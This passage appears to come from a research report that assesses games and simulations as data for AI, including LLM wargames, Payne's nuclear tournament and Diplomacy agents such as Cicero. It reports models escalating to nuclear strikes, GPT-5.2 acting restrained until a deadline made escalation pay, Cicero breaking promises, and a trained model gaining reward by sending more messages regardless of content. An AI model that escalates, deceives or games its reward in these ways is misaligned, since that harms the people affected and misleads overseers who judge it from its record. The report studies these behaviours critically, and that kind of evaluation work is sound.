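The repeated sessions also revealed how little one game can establish about a player. Judging by how consistent the months were within a single game, Danner and colleagues had estimated the reliability of the Tailorshop score at 0.96, where 1 means no random error. Once people had played again months later, the estimates were 0.52 and 0.42. The months of one game are probably not separate tests, because a factory in good shape tends to stay that way. Averaging several games would help. If one game has a reliability of 0.47, the standard formula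 for four games gives:

(4 × 0.47) / (1 + 3 × 0.47) ≈ 0.78

This assumes that practice doesn't change what the game measures. An AI system could play four hundred sessions, whereas four are a lot to ask of an employee.

### Assessment centres

Employers have used simulated work for decades to choose staff. In an assessment centre, job candidates do several exercises, such as dealing with a full inbox or calming an angry customer played by an actor, while trained assessors rate them. Many researchers have compared these ratings with job performance.

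Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, put the average correlation at 0.33. An influential 1998 review had put it at 0.37, and their own estimate a year earlier was 0.29. All three figures are corrected for random error in the measure of job performance, so the correlations an employer would observe are lower. Correlations also vary between employers, and under the 0.29 estimate about one workplace in ten would have a correlation below 0.17.

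Tests in which candidates do a piece of the actual job also average 0.33, while general ability tests average 0.23 on the latest figures. Sackett and colleagues conclude that measures designed for a particular job tend to predict better than measures of broad traits. This is a reason to prefer simulations that resemble the decisions of interest. It also fits the modest correlation of 0.31 between Tailorshop and the spacecraft, two simulations meant to measure the same general skill.

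Comparisons between separate reviews can mislead because the jobs and the measures of performance differ. Sackett, Shewach and Keiser (2017), in *Assessment Centers Versus Cognitive Ability Tests*, addressed this by using 17 samples in which the same people had completed both an assessment center and a cognitive ability test. They challenged the older view that ability tests predict performance better.

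It is less clear what the assessors are measuring. They usually score qualities such as leadership or planning, assuming that a person who plans well in one exercise will plan well in the next. Dewberry (2024) argues in *Assessment centers do not measure competencies* that the ratings do not capture such stable qualities. An overall rating can still predict performance if he is right, but a developer should be wary of training a judge on the separate scores for leadership and planning.

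In most of this evidence, little time separates the test from the measure of job performance. Sackett and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the studies in reviews of selection methods tested people who already had the job, rather than testing applicants and following up later. Danner and colleagues likewise collected supervisors' ratings at about the time people played. Only the business-game studies, which are much smaller, had a five-year gap between play and outcome.

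### How often the better player does better at work

A correlation is easier to grasp as a bet. Take two people at random, find out which did better in the simulation, and bet that the same person does better at work. If both measures follow bell curves, the chance of winning with a correlation of r is:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With a correlation of 0.19, the better of two Tailorshop players is also the better-rated employee about 56% of the time (0.5 + arcsin(0.19)/π ≈ 0.56).

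| Evidence | Measure in the simulation | Measure at work | Correlation | Better player is ahead at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danner and colleagues, 158 employees | Months of growth in Tailorshop | Supervisor's rating | 0.19 | 56% |
| Wolfe and Roberts, 82 graduates | Results of own company | Salary after five years | 0.27 | 59% |
| Wolfe and Roberts, 142 graduates | Teammates' rankings | Promotions in five years | 0.32 | 60% |
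| Sackett and colleagues, many studies | Assessors' ratings | Job performance | 0.33 | 61% |
| Kersting, 73 policemen | Score in a simulation | Supervisor's rating | 0.37 | 62% |

The percentages are approximate, because promotions and months of growth are counts and don't follow a bell curve closely. All of them are above 50% but far from certainty. Odds like these can benefit an employer who hires hundreds of people, but they are much less useful to someone deciding whether to trust one particular adviser.

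### Pay, ability and single decisions

Salary and promotion are poor measures of judgment. In the second business-game study, accountants started on higher pay than marketing graduates, 41 people took further degrees that interrupted their earnings, and the researchers did not adjust for local living costs. People's reports of their pay were also unreliable. When Wolfe and Roberts asked people for their previous year's salary, the answers correlated only 0.66 with what they had reported that year. Norris and Snyder found that graduates in larger organisations reported fewer promotions, a difference unrelated to how well they made decisions.

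Supervisors' ratings are closer to the work itself, but in Danner and colleagues' sample they did not correlate with income, so at least one of the two measures, and possibly both, must be a bad guide to the quality of a person's decisions. Most of the graduates had also had little chance to make the kind of strategic decisions that a game about running a whole company demands. After five years, only a few had reached middle management, and four were running small firms of their own.

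Noise of this kind usually weakens a correlation, so the real link between play and good judgment could be stronger than the figures suggest. Ability works in the opposite direction. In the first business-game study, the game index correlated 0.44 with students' grades in their main subject, and those grades correlated 0.25 with later salary. Removing the part of the link that grades can explain leaves:

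(0.27 − 0.25 × 0.44) / √((1 − 0.25²)(1 − 0.44²)) ≈ 0.18

With 82 people, a correlation of 0.18 could easily be due to chance. Wolfe and Roberts drew a more favourable conclusion from a regression in which game earnings, grades and an English test together explained 38% of the variation in salary. That figure is hard to reconcile with the simple correlations in the same report, which suggest that game earnings and grades would explain about 9% and the English test almost nothing on its own. The regression may have used a smaller group with complete records.

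The link between game performance and later success at work, whatever its size, does not show that students learned anything by playing. Every student in these studies played, so there was no comparison group of similar students who hadn't. Those who did well may already have been more capable. A game that identifies capable people is enough for an employer, but an AI system trained on a game has to learn the skill there and then use it elsewhere. Experiments with the board game Diplomacy test this more directly.

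Ranking people is also much easier than grading a single decision, because a game adds up many decisions and luck partly cancels out. Suppose skill accounts for only 2% of the variation in how any one decision turns out, and the rest is independent luck. By the same formula as for repeated games, the total over 100 such decisions would have a reliability of about 0.67, which is enough to sort strong players from weak ones. The result of one decision would still be almost no evidence of whether it was wise.

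A game can even rank people correctly while rewarding the wrong decisions. Suppose a business game makes advertising twice as effective as it really is. Diligent students notice this in the results, spend heavily on advertising, and win. Their diligence also helps them do well in their careers, so the game predicts success at work. But a model trained to win the game would learn to overspend on advertising. Experienced managers might resist that lesson. Norris and Snyder cite experiments by Babb and colleagues in which business people relied on their experience, while students relied more on the computer's output. A system that learns only from the game's results would, like the students, rely on that output.

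## The same kinds of crisis played by experts and by language models

Experienced people are the scarcest part of a wargame. The cyber crisis game needed 580 of them, while a language model can play the same kind of crisis repeatedly, in minutes each time. If its choices matched those of experts, developers could collect almost unlimited choice data.

### Experts and simulated teams in the Taiwan Strait

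*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the first detailed comparison of experts and language models in a wargame. In its scenario, set in 2026, a crowd of small Chinese militia boats confronts an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near the Taiwan Strait. Teams advise the president on when the ships may fire and how far to trust a new AI-controlled weapon. By the second move, the president has set the weapon to automatic and a misfire has caused Chinese casualties. The teams then recommend a response. This move starts from the same situation whatever a team chose in the first, so the game doesn't show what those choices would have led to.

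The players were 107 people from universities, intelligence agencies, the armed forces and government, divided into 21 teams. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now several generations old, then played 80 simulated games each. In each game, one model wrote the whole discussion among six imaginary players and then the team's decision.

Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 chose eight. "About as often" means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, which is a low bar with so few human teams. If half of all teams choose an action, the margin of error for the gap between 21 human teams and 80 simulated ones is:

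1.96 × √(0.25/21 + 0.25/80) ≈ 0.24

An action could count as a match even if the simulated teams were 20 percentage points too aggressive on it. The count also gives every action the same weight, although a mistake about opening fire on Chinese vessels matters far more than one about economic incentives. GPT-3.5 had more matches than GPT-4, but it chose to open fire 23 percentage points more often.

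In discussion, the simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, a "farcical harmony" that persisted even when they were told to debate. In the cyber game, by contrast, one real team overruled its own head of state. Lamparth and colleagues also described every member of some simulated teams as a strict pacifist, and every member of others as an aggressive sociopath. Neither description significantly changed what the teams did. The models seem to have played much the same team whatever the description, so they could not show how different kinds of people would handle the crisis, even where their average was right.

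Longer simulated discussions led the models to make more aggressive choices, which brought them closer to the experts, but also to choose more actions than the experts did. The researchers chose the discussion length for the final comparison after seeing these results, so the comparison may slightly overstate how well the models match the experts.

In a later version of the study, Lamparth and colleagues doubled the human sample to 214 experts in 48 teams and added a newer model, GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 now matched the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. A larger sample makes small differences easier to detect, so the number of matches would normally fall. Instead it rose, which suggests that some of the earlier mismatches were quirks of the first 21 teams. But the simulated discussions were still harmonious, and describing the players as pacifists or sociopaths still had little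 effect. GPT-4o, the most capable of the three models, had the fewest matches and became more aggressive than the experts as its discussions grew longer.

The later version is more encouraging about how players react to changes in the scenario. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China wanted to escalate. Only China's attitude significantly affected the choices of the experts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 also reacted to the crew's training. This similarity between experts and models resembles Kertzer's finding about elites and the public. It is weak evidence, though, because two of the three changes had no detectable effect on the experts, and a model can match that by ignoring them.

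### Newer models against students

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, with groups of MBA students in four simulations. Three were about international disputes and one was about a wildfire. Each group represented a government, company or other organisation, and in each round it picked one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six options.

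The models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Random picks from lists of that length would agree 17% to 33% of the time, so by the second round the models were predicting the students little better than chance. The fall is more worrying than the low starting point because long-horizon decisions depend on what happened earlier.

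It is less clear how well any substitute could have done, because only one group of students made each decision and nobody measured how often two groups in the same role would agree. If two groups agreed half the time, a model that agreed with one of them 54% of the time would be as good a substitute as another group of students. The students were also not experts, so the comparison is weak evidence of how officials would choose.

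Using several models does not make up for having too few people, because six models that share some of the same habits provide less information than six independent teams. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among the six models was 0.41, and it fell to 0.39 when the researchers added the students.

### Three models in command of nuclear weapons

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a tournament in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other, which the models in those two studies did not do. Each game was between two invented nuclear powers, one with better technology and the other with a larger army. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

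On every turn, both leaders choose simultaneously from 30 actions, which range from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional assault to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Each has to guess what the other will do. The leader who took the more forceful action then gains territory, and gains more if the gap between the two actions is wider. A side that gets far enough ahead wins immediately. Nuclear-level actions also carry a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that makes the action more extreme, and only the side that suffers the accident knows it was unintended.

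A turn has three steps:

1. **Reflect.** The model assesses the crisis, its own skill at judging the rival, and whether the rival keeps its word.
2. **Forecast.** It predicts the rival's next action and states how confident it is.
3. **Decide.** It announces an intended action, chooses a real one, which may be different, and explains how its choice fits its forecast.

The text from each step feeds into the next, leaving about 780,000 words of reasoning written before the choices it concerns. Human games rarely leave such a record. Payne accepts that the written reasons may not be what produced a choice, and people's accounts of their own decisions have the same problem.

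| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached nuclear use | Threatened cities or worse | Attacked cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

The win counts exclude games a model played against a copy of itself. The percentages are shares of each model's 14 appearances, and a game against a copy counts as two appearances.

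At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Payne reports tactical nuclear use (strikes with battlefield weapons) in 95% of games and threats against cities in 76%. There were three attacks on cities. Gemini chose one, and the other two resulted when accidents escalated less extreme actions by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, not even a symbolic one.

The figure of 95% is easy to misread, because it counts games and a game contains many choices. Payne counts 28 actions at or above the level of tactical use that had a later turn to respond to them, out of about 650 choices in all. Even if both sides had also taken such an action on the last turn of every game, the share would be only about 11%. Small risks add up quickly over a long game. Someone who used a nuclear weapon in just 2% of decisions, independently each time, would produce at least one use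 in a game of average length (about 31 choices) with probability:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

The threshold may also include some games in which nobody fired anything, because two of the actions ranked above a tactical strike are threats to destroy cities.

Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made it hard for models to give in. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, a player who concedes while the rival attacks loses territory, and territory decides the game. The scenarios also discourage concessions. Players read in one that backing down will make allies defect, and in another that survival requires "decisive nuclear action". Civilian deaths do not reduce anyone's score. SIGNAL's scoreboard may also have influenced how human players behaved, but the pressure to escalate is stronger in Payne's game.

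### GPT-5.2 under a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline against other models, and its most extreme action in a typical game was to move nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and typically went as far as threatening cities.

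It reached the level of nuclear use in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline. If the deadline made no difference and those nine cases had fallen at random among the 14 appearances, the chance of this split would be 6 in 2,002, or about 0.3%.

The clearest example of an end-of-game effect is a contest for mineral deposits in which whoever held more territory after turn 15 won everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", then ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won. SIGNAL gave only weak evidence of this effect in people, but GPT-5.2 stated the reasoning outright.

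GPT-5.2's earlier restraint made these attacks more effective. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out, and predicted that it would launch an all-out conventional effort. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident turned them into an attack on cities.

Payne acknowledges that he did not test the deadline separately, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. Two of those scenarios described a threat to the state's survival. But the average forcefulness of Claude's and Gemini's actions hardly changed, so the scenarios did not simply provoke every model. Payne also mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the scenario about an imminent first strike, when nothing enforced its deadline. Those rounds are not among the nine open-ended games he analyses.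 Playing one scenario many times with and without a deadline would be an easy way to separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

The reversal also affects the use of such games for oversight and training. Someone who had watched only the open-ended games would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was too timid to be dangerous. A system that learned from the winners would have learned opposite lessons from the two sets of games, because Claude won all three games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one.

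### Data about models or about people

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that treating such tournaments as wargames is a category error. Ankit Panda studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Andrew Reddie is one of SIGNAL's designers. A wargame is a way to study how people judge a situation under pressure, including what they overlook, how colleagues sway them and how they explain themselves afterwards. Panda and Reddie praise Payne's design and think data on how language models play is worth having, but they say it reveals little about a nuclear crisis between human leaders.

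Panda and Reddie also suggest why models escalate, though they admit that this is conjecture. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, while few authors have written about how to end a nuclear war early or live with a defeat. In public, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing they would use them. Officials express their doubts in private, so little of what they say about them reaches a model's training data. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists write more about restraint, partly because future models will be trained on it.

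Payne puts more weight on the later stage of training, reinforcement learning based on people's ratings. He mainly credits this stage with GPT-5.2's restraint, although Panda and Reddie describe him as blaming it for escalation. He thinks it set a high threshold for violence, which the model could still cross when defeat loomed. He can't confirm this from outside OpenAI.

The published literature can't be the whole explanation, because the three models presumably learned from many of the same books and articles yet played very differently. In one scenario about alliances, two copies of GPT-5.2 did no more than hint at nuclear weapons in 40 turns, while Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns.

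### The same model in different experiments

GPT-5.2 has since been tested in two other nuclear experiments, with very different results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for a single multiple-choice decision in each of 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last round of a contest in which only their side has nuclear weapons. A launch guarantees victory with no risk of retaliation, and the instructions say that the leadership expects to win.

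| Experiment | Decision | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One answer about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Many turns against a rival | 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | Many turns against a rival | 8 of 8 appearances |
| Touchent, in English | Last round, no retaliation possible | 100% of runs |

Part of the difference arises because one study counts answers and another counts whole games. The rest probably reflects the incentives. Jensen and colleagues' scenarios have no score to win, while the rules of Touchent's game make launching nuclear weapons the best move. The measured rate of nuclear use by AI players could therefore vary widely depending on the game a researcher chooses.

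Details that probably wouldn't matter to a person can also change a model's answer. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, shuffling the options, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of prompts. For 24% of prompts, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. In otherwise identical scenarios, models chose a nuclear option an average of 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. That difference may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines.

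Language had a larger effect on some models. Touchent gave the models the same problem in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. When its side was winning, it launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs, while Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of English runs and 13% of Japanese runs. GPT-5.2 and four other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

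A poor translation could have caused such a gap, especially since another Claude model had translated the prompts. So Touchent tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the scenario where its side was winning, varying the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% launched | 37% launched |
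| Japanese prompt | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The prompt is identical across each row apart from the instruction about reasoning, so translation can't explain the fall from 93% to 37%. When the model reasoned in Japanese, it often brought up the moral consequences of killing millions, which were not in the prompt. This gives some support to Panda and Reddie's view that the available writing matters, since Japanese texts discuss nuclear weapons differently from English ones. In English runs, the model launched 40% of the time without any instruction about reasoning and 93% of the time when told to think in English, which it would presumably have done anyway. That difference is just as much of a problem for anyone hoping to use the model as a substitute player.

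Touchent tested no Japanese officials, or any other people, so there is no evidence that a model representing a Japanese official would make more similar choices to a real one if it reasoned in Japanese.

### What calibration would take

Payne argues that AI simulation will be a powerful tool "only if properly calibrated against known patterns of human reasoning". He does not claim that his models can already stand in for people. Once researchers know where models reason like people and where they don't, they could run thousands of games, which would be impossible with human players. He already sees some similarities, such as GPT-5.2's wishful thinking about its rivals. But no people played his game, so he is comparing the models with history and theory.

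Other researchers describe the same gap. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their scenarios and want experts to supply some. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which had eight models bargain over Greenland, calls for students or experts to play the same game with the same roles and eight actions. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) avoids the issue by not claiming that its models behave like human leaders or states.

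Calibration would work well if the models' errors were consistent. Suppose simulated teams chose force 20 percentage points more often than experts in each of ten crises. A researcher could run the eleventh with models alone and subtract 20 points from the result. If the gap instead ranged from 10 points too low to 50 points too high, no correction would help much. The evidence so far suggests that the gap is unstable. Deadlines, the language used for reasoning and the length of a simulated discussion all shift the models' choices, and there is no reason to expect experts' choices to shift by the same amounts. A fair test would be to set aside some of the crises that experts had played, adjust the models using the rest, and check whether the adjusted models predicted the experts' choices in the crises set aside.

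That test would need many experts. To estimate how often human teams choose an action to within 10 percentage points, when about half of them do, takes:

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 96 teams

That is nearly the size of the whole cyber crisis game, and it covers only one version of one crisis. Models could save human effort only if one such calibration held for many other crises.

Developers who skipped this step and trained a new system to imitate AI players would pass on an older model's habits, including whatever kept its answers from reflecting the difference between a pacifist and a sociopath. Panda and Reddie see better uses for language models in games where people still make the choices that are recorded. A model could draft the scenario, suggest how an adversary might respond, help referees judge an unusual move, or search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when players' reasons did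 not fit their decisions.

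## Diplomacy games as training data

SIGNAL's 425 games are few compared with the 125,261 games of the board game Diplomacy that hobbyists had played on the website webDiplomacy by 2022. Researchers at Meta used records of those games to train Cicero, an AI system that negotiated with people and usually outscored them. More recently, companies and universities have trained language models on games, hoping the skills will transfer to other work.

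### Seven powers that need one another

Diplomacy is set in Europe just before the First World War. Each of seven players controls a power such as France or Turkey, starts with three or four units (armies and fleets), and tries to capture cities and regions called supply centres. A player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, write their orders, and reveal them all at once. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring province, or support another unit, including another player's. A fleet can also carry an army across water.

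Players need to negotiate because units of equal strength block each other, so an attack on a defended province fails without support. Suppose Austria and Germany both want Bohemia. Austria's army in Vienna will enter if Italy's army in Tyrolia supports that exact move, and Italy may want help elsewhere in return. The agreement isn't binding, and Austria learns whether Italy kept its word only when the orders are revealed.

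Calculating a good move is also hard, although the game has no dice. A unit has 26 legal orders on average, so a player with five units has about 26⁵, or nearly 12 million, combinations to choose from. A player late in the game may have 17 units.

### Self-play without human partners

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an AI system can learn by playing against copies of itself. With enough computing power, this leads to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee doesn't hold when players can cooperate, because copies of a system may settle on ways of cooperating that people don't share.

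*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a system that learned to play a version of Diplomacy without messages and never saw a human game. In a two-player variant, DORA took 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players. In the seven-player game, it played against six copies of SearchBot, an older program that had learned from human games, and scored 11%, below an equal share of 14.3%.

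A single SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%, so this result doesn't mean that DORA had learned to play badly. Even two DORAs trained separately by the same method couldn't work together. When one played among six copies of the other, it scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which was outnumbered. Two allies attacking a province have to agree on which unit moves and which supports. Either arrangement works if both follow it, but the attack fails if each expects the other to move.

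An AI system that learned statecraft only from copies of itself could have the same problem. It might become very good at reading signals and keeping bargains that no real government would recognise.

### How Cicero learned from human games

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how Cicero combined human records with planning. The researchers trained a language model on 12.9 million messages from the 40,408 webDiplomacy games that included conversations. The model learned to write like a Diplomacy player, but imitation alone would not have made it negotiate better than one, so the researchers connected it to a planner. The planner uses the board and the conversation so far to predict what everyone will do, then chooses a move for Cicero and a move to seek from the other player. The language model writes a message to fit both moves, and filters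 remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much to an enemy.

To train the language model this way, the researchers had to label each old message with the moves it proposed. The moves that players went on to make were unreliable labels, because players lie and change their minds, so the researchers trained a labelling model on exchanges in which the players seemed to be telling the truth. In a small test, its labels matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method. Developers who train on wargame transcripts would need a similar step, because wargame players may also give orders that contradict what they said.

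Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who were not told they were playing an AI system. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double their average of 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The league gave players only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which may have helped hide Cicero's occasional mistakes.

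### Human choices as a guide or a target

Cicero's planner uses a method that balances the estimated value of a move against how often people make it. In its basic form, the rule is:

chance of a move ∝ human frequency × exp(value / λ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results are scaled to add up to 1. The value is an estimate of how well the game will go after the move. The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight human habit gets.

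Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20% of the time, while the planner gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 2. With λ = 1:

A: 0.8 × e¹ ≈ 2.17

B: 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48

chance of B: 1.48 / (2.17 + 1.48) ≈ 0.40

With λ = 0.25, dividing by λ turns the values into 4 and 8:

A: 0.8 × e⁴ ≈ 43.7

B: 0.2 × e⁸ ≈ 596.2

chance of B: 596.2 / (43.7 + 596.2) ≈ 0.93

If λ is very large, the chance of B stays close to 20% and the system imitates people, including their mistakes. If λ is small, human choices still guide the planner towards sensible moves, but a moderate advantage in value can outweigh a strong human preference. In this example, the two moves become equally likely when B's advantage is λ × ln 4, or about 1.4 times λ. Even with a small λ, the system can't choose a move with a human frequency of zero, however good it is.

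Using human choices as a guide helps only if the estimated values are accurate. If the planner has overrated B and A is the better move, reducing λ from 1 to 0.25 raises the chance of choosing B from 40% to 93%. A developer working with wargame records would therefore have to decide whether to trust the players or the adjudication more. With records from Millennium Challenge, for example, a small λ would have given great weight to results that the referees had changed.

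*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested several settings of λ in Diplomacy without messages. Its values are on a different scale, so its λ can't be compared with the one in the example. At λ = 0.1, the system predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against imitators. At λ = 0.001, which gives human habits only a little weight, it scored slightly higher than a planner that ignored them and still predicted human moves better.

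Planning also improved predictions of human moves in chess and Go. In chess, adding a search for good moves to an imitation model raised its accuracy in predicting the moves of fairly strong players from 53.2% to 54.3%. The small gain makes sense because strong players look ahead, and a model that only copies them learns to do this imperfectly. Data about which positions lead to victory can therefore improve a model of how people choose.

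Cicero uses a larger λ to predict other players than to choose its own move, so its predictions stay closer to human play than its own moves have to. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions of a system called Diplodocus that were trained using the same idea. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, the two versions ranked first and third among the 43 human and AI players who played at least five games. DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, but the better version's average score was about twice DORA's, 27% to 13%.

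### Strong tactics and weak persuasion

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Cicero's results meant that it had learned to negotiate as well as people do. The study used 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. Cicero was clearly strong, but its 20 wins exaggerate its advantage.

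Before each round of negotiation, the researchers recorded each player's planned moves. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the other player then made a suggested move they had not planned. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9%. In another 180 games played only by copies of Cicero, sending meaningful messages instead of random ones gained at most about 0.2 supply centres, a difference that could easily be chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

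Cicero's victories are therefore good evidence of the quality of its moves but not of its messages. A judge trained to prefer messages from games that Cicero won would learn to rate highly messages that had contributed little to winning.

People also treated Cicero differently when they knew that an AI system was playing. They judged 14.4% of its messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. In an automatic check, Cicero broke its promises to people about half as often as people did, although only about half of the flagged violations were real. People also reported lying more to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of their messages to one another. A system's record against people who think it is human may be a poor guide to how well it would negotiate with people who know it is an AI.

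Cicero also did not account for some of the long-term consequences that make Diplomacy a long-horizon game. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it modeled conversation only in terms of the current turn's moves. It did not plan for how a broken promise in spring might affect an alliance three game years later.

### A claim about customer service

Cicero was built to play Diplomacy, so its results don't show whether training on the game helps with other tasks. Good Start Labs, a company that trains AI systems on games, claims that it does. Its chief executive reports in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game* (Duffy, 2026) that training Qwen3-235B, a language model from Alibaba, on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy improved the model's results on other games, such as the card game Hanabi, by more than 10%. The model also did better on Tau2, a test of customer-service conversations, and AssetOpsBench,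 a test of industrial tasks such as equipment maintenance.

Duffy's explanation is that Diplomacy teaches a model to keep track of context, adjust to changing priorities and communicate strategically, all of which a customer-service agent also has to do. This is plausible, since a customer may change a request mid-conversation much as an ally may change sides. But the public account gives no scores for the two workplace tests and describes no control runs.

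Good Start Labs' technical description, *Diplomacy RL*, gives more detail on the training of what appears to be the same model. The model always played France, against six copies of Grok 4 Fast, a language model that did not learn during training. It played 3,184 episodes of ten phases each, where a phase is a round of moves, retreats or adjustments to the number of units. Ten phases cover only the first few years of a game. The run stopped after 25 of a planned 240 updates to the model, and the company had set up no separate test to measure progress during training.

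The reward came from gaining and holding supply centres, with a bonus of 0.02 for each message sent while players were planning moves. By the last recorded update, France had an average of 4.87 centres, which is 1.87 more than the three it starts with. If that is the count at the end of an episode, and France had somehow held all those centres from the first phase, the centres would have earned:

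1.87 + 10 × 0.2 × 1.87 ≈ 5.6

The average reward was 7.0. Messages were the only other source of positive reward, so they must have supplied at least 1.4 points per episode, which takes about 70 messages. Their actual share was probably larger, since France captured the extra centres gradually. The model learned to gain territory, but some of its apparent progress came from sending more messages, regardless of their content.

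Several things besides strategy could explain the better results on the workplace tests. During training, the model had to use 12 software tools correctly over conversations that grew to an average of 221 turns, and it lost points for malformed requests. Customer-service tests also require long conversations and correct tool use. A useful control would be to train another copy of Qwen3 for the same length of time, with the same tools, on a routine task such as updating a calendar. If that copy improved as much, the strategy in Diplomacy would not be the reason. Training a copy on Diplomacy with random rewards would show whether the score mattered, and repeating the runs would show how much the results vary by chance.

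The model's instructions also have to be the same before and after training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's record as France from three wins in ten games to nine just by rewriting its instructions to encourage attacks. A researcher who changed both the instructions and the training could easily attribute an improvement to the wrong one.

Good Start Labs has a commercial interest in the result. According to Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025), the company was set up to generate training data from games for leading AI laboratories. Every, an online publisher, started the company and also published Duffy's article. The claim may still be true, and Good Start Labs has released the trained model, so other people can test it. But the report of an improvement is weak evidence because it comes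 from a seller and includes no scores or controls.

### From noughts and crosses to mathematics

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, provide a more thorough test of transfer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, by having it play against itself at noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. An earlier method, SPIRAL, rewards only winning. Feng and colleagues worried that this would teach facts such as "a king beats a queen", which are useless outside the game, so they also had GPT-4 grade the reasoning. The training signal for a game is:

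result × transferability + 0.2 × development

The result measures how the player did compared with its usual performance. Transferability runs from 0 to 1 and is high for general methods, such as listing the possible cases and calculating an expected value. Development runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the reasoning builds on earlier turns. A win through card-specific reasoning may therefore earn almost nothing. Oddly, a loss through card-specific reasoning may also receive almost no penalty, while a loss through general reasoning receives the full penalty.

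On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the model's score rose from 10% to 20%, which is only three more problems out of 30. On a 40-problem competition test, its score rose from 50% to 60%, while a model trained with SPIRAL scored 45%. The SPIRAL model solved only two fewer problems than the untrained model, which is too small a difference to show that rewarding wins alone does harm. On a third mathematics test, SPIRAL reached 42.3%, slightly above STRATAGEM's 41.5% and far above the untrained model's 24.3%.

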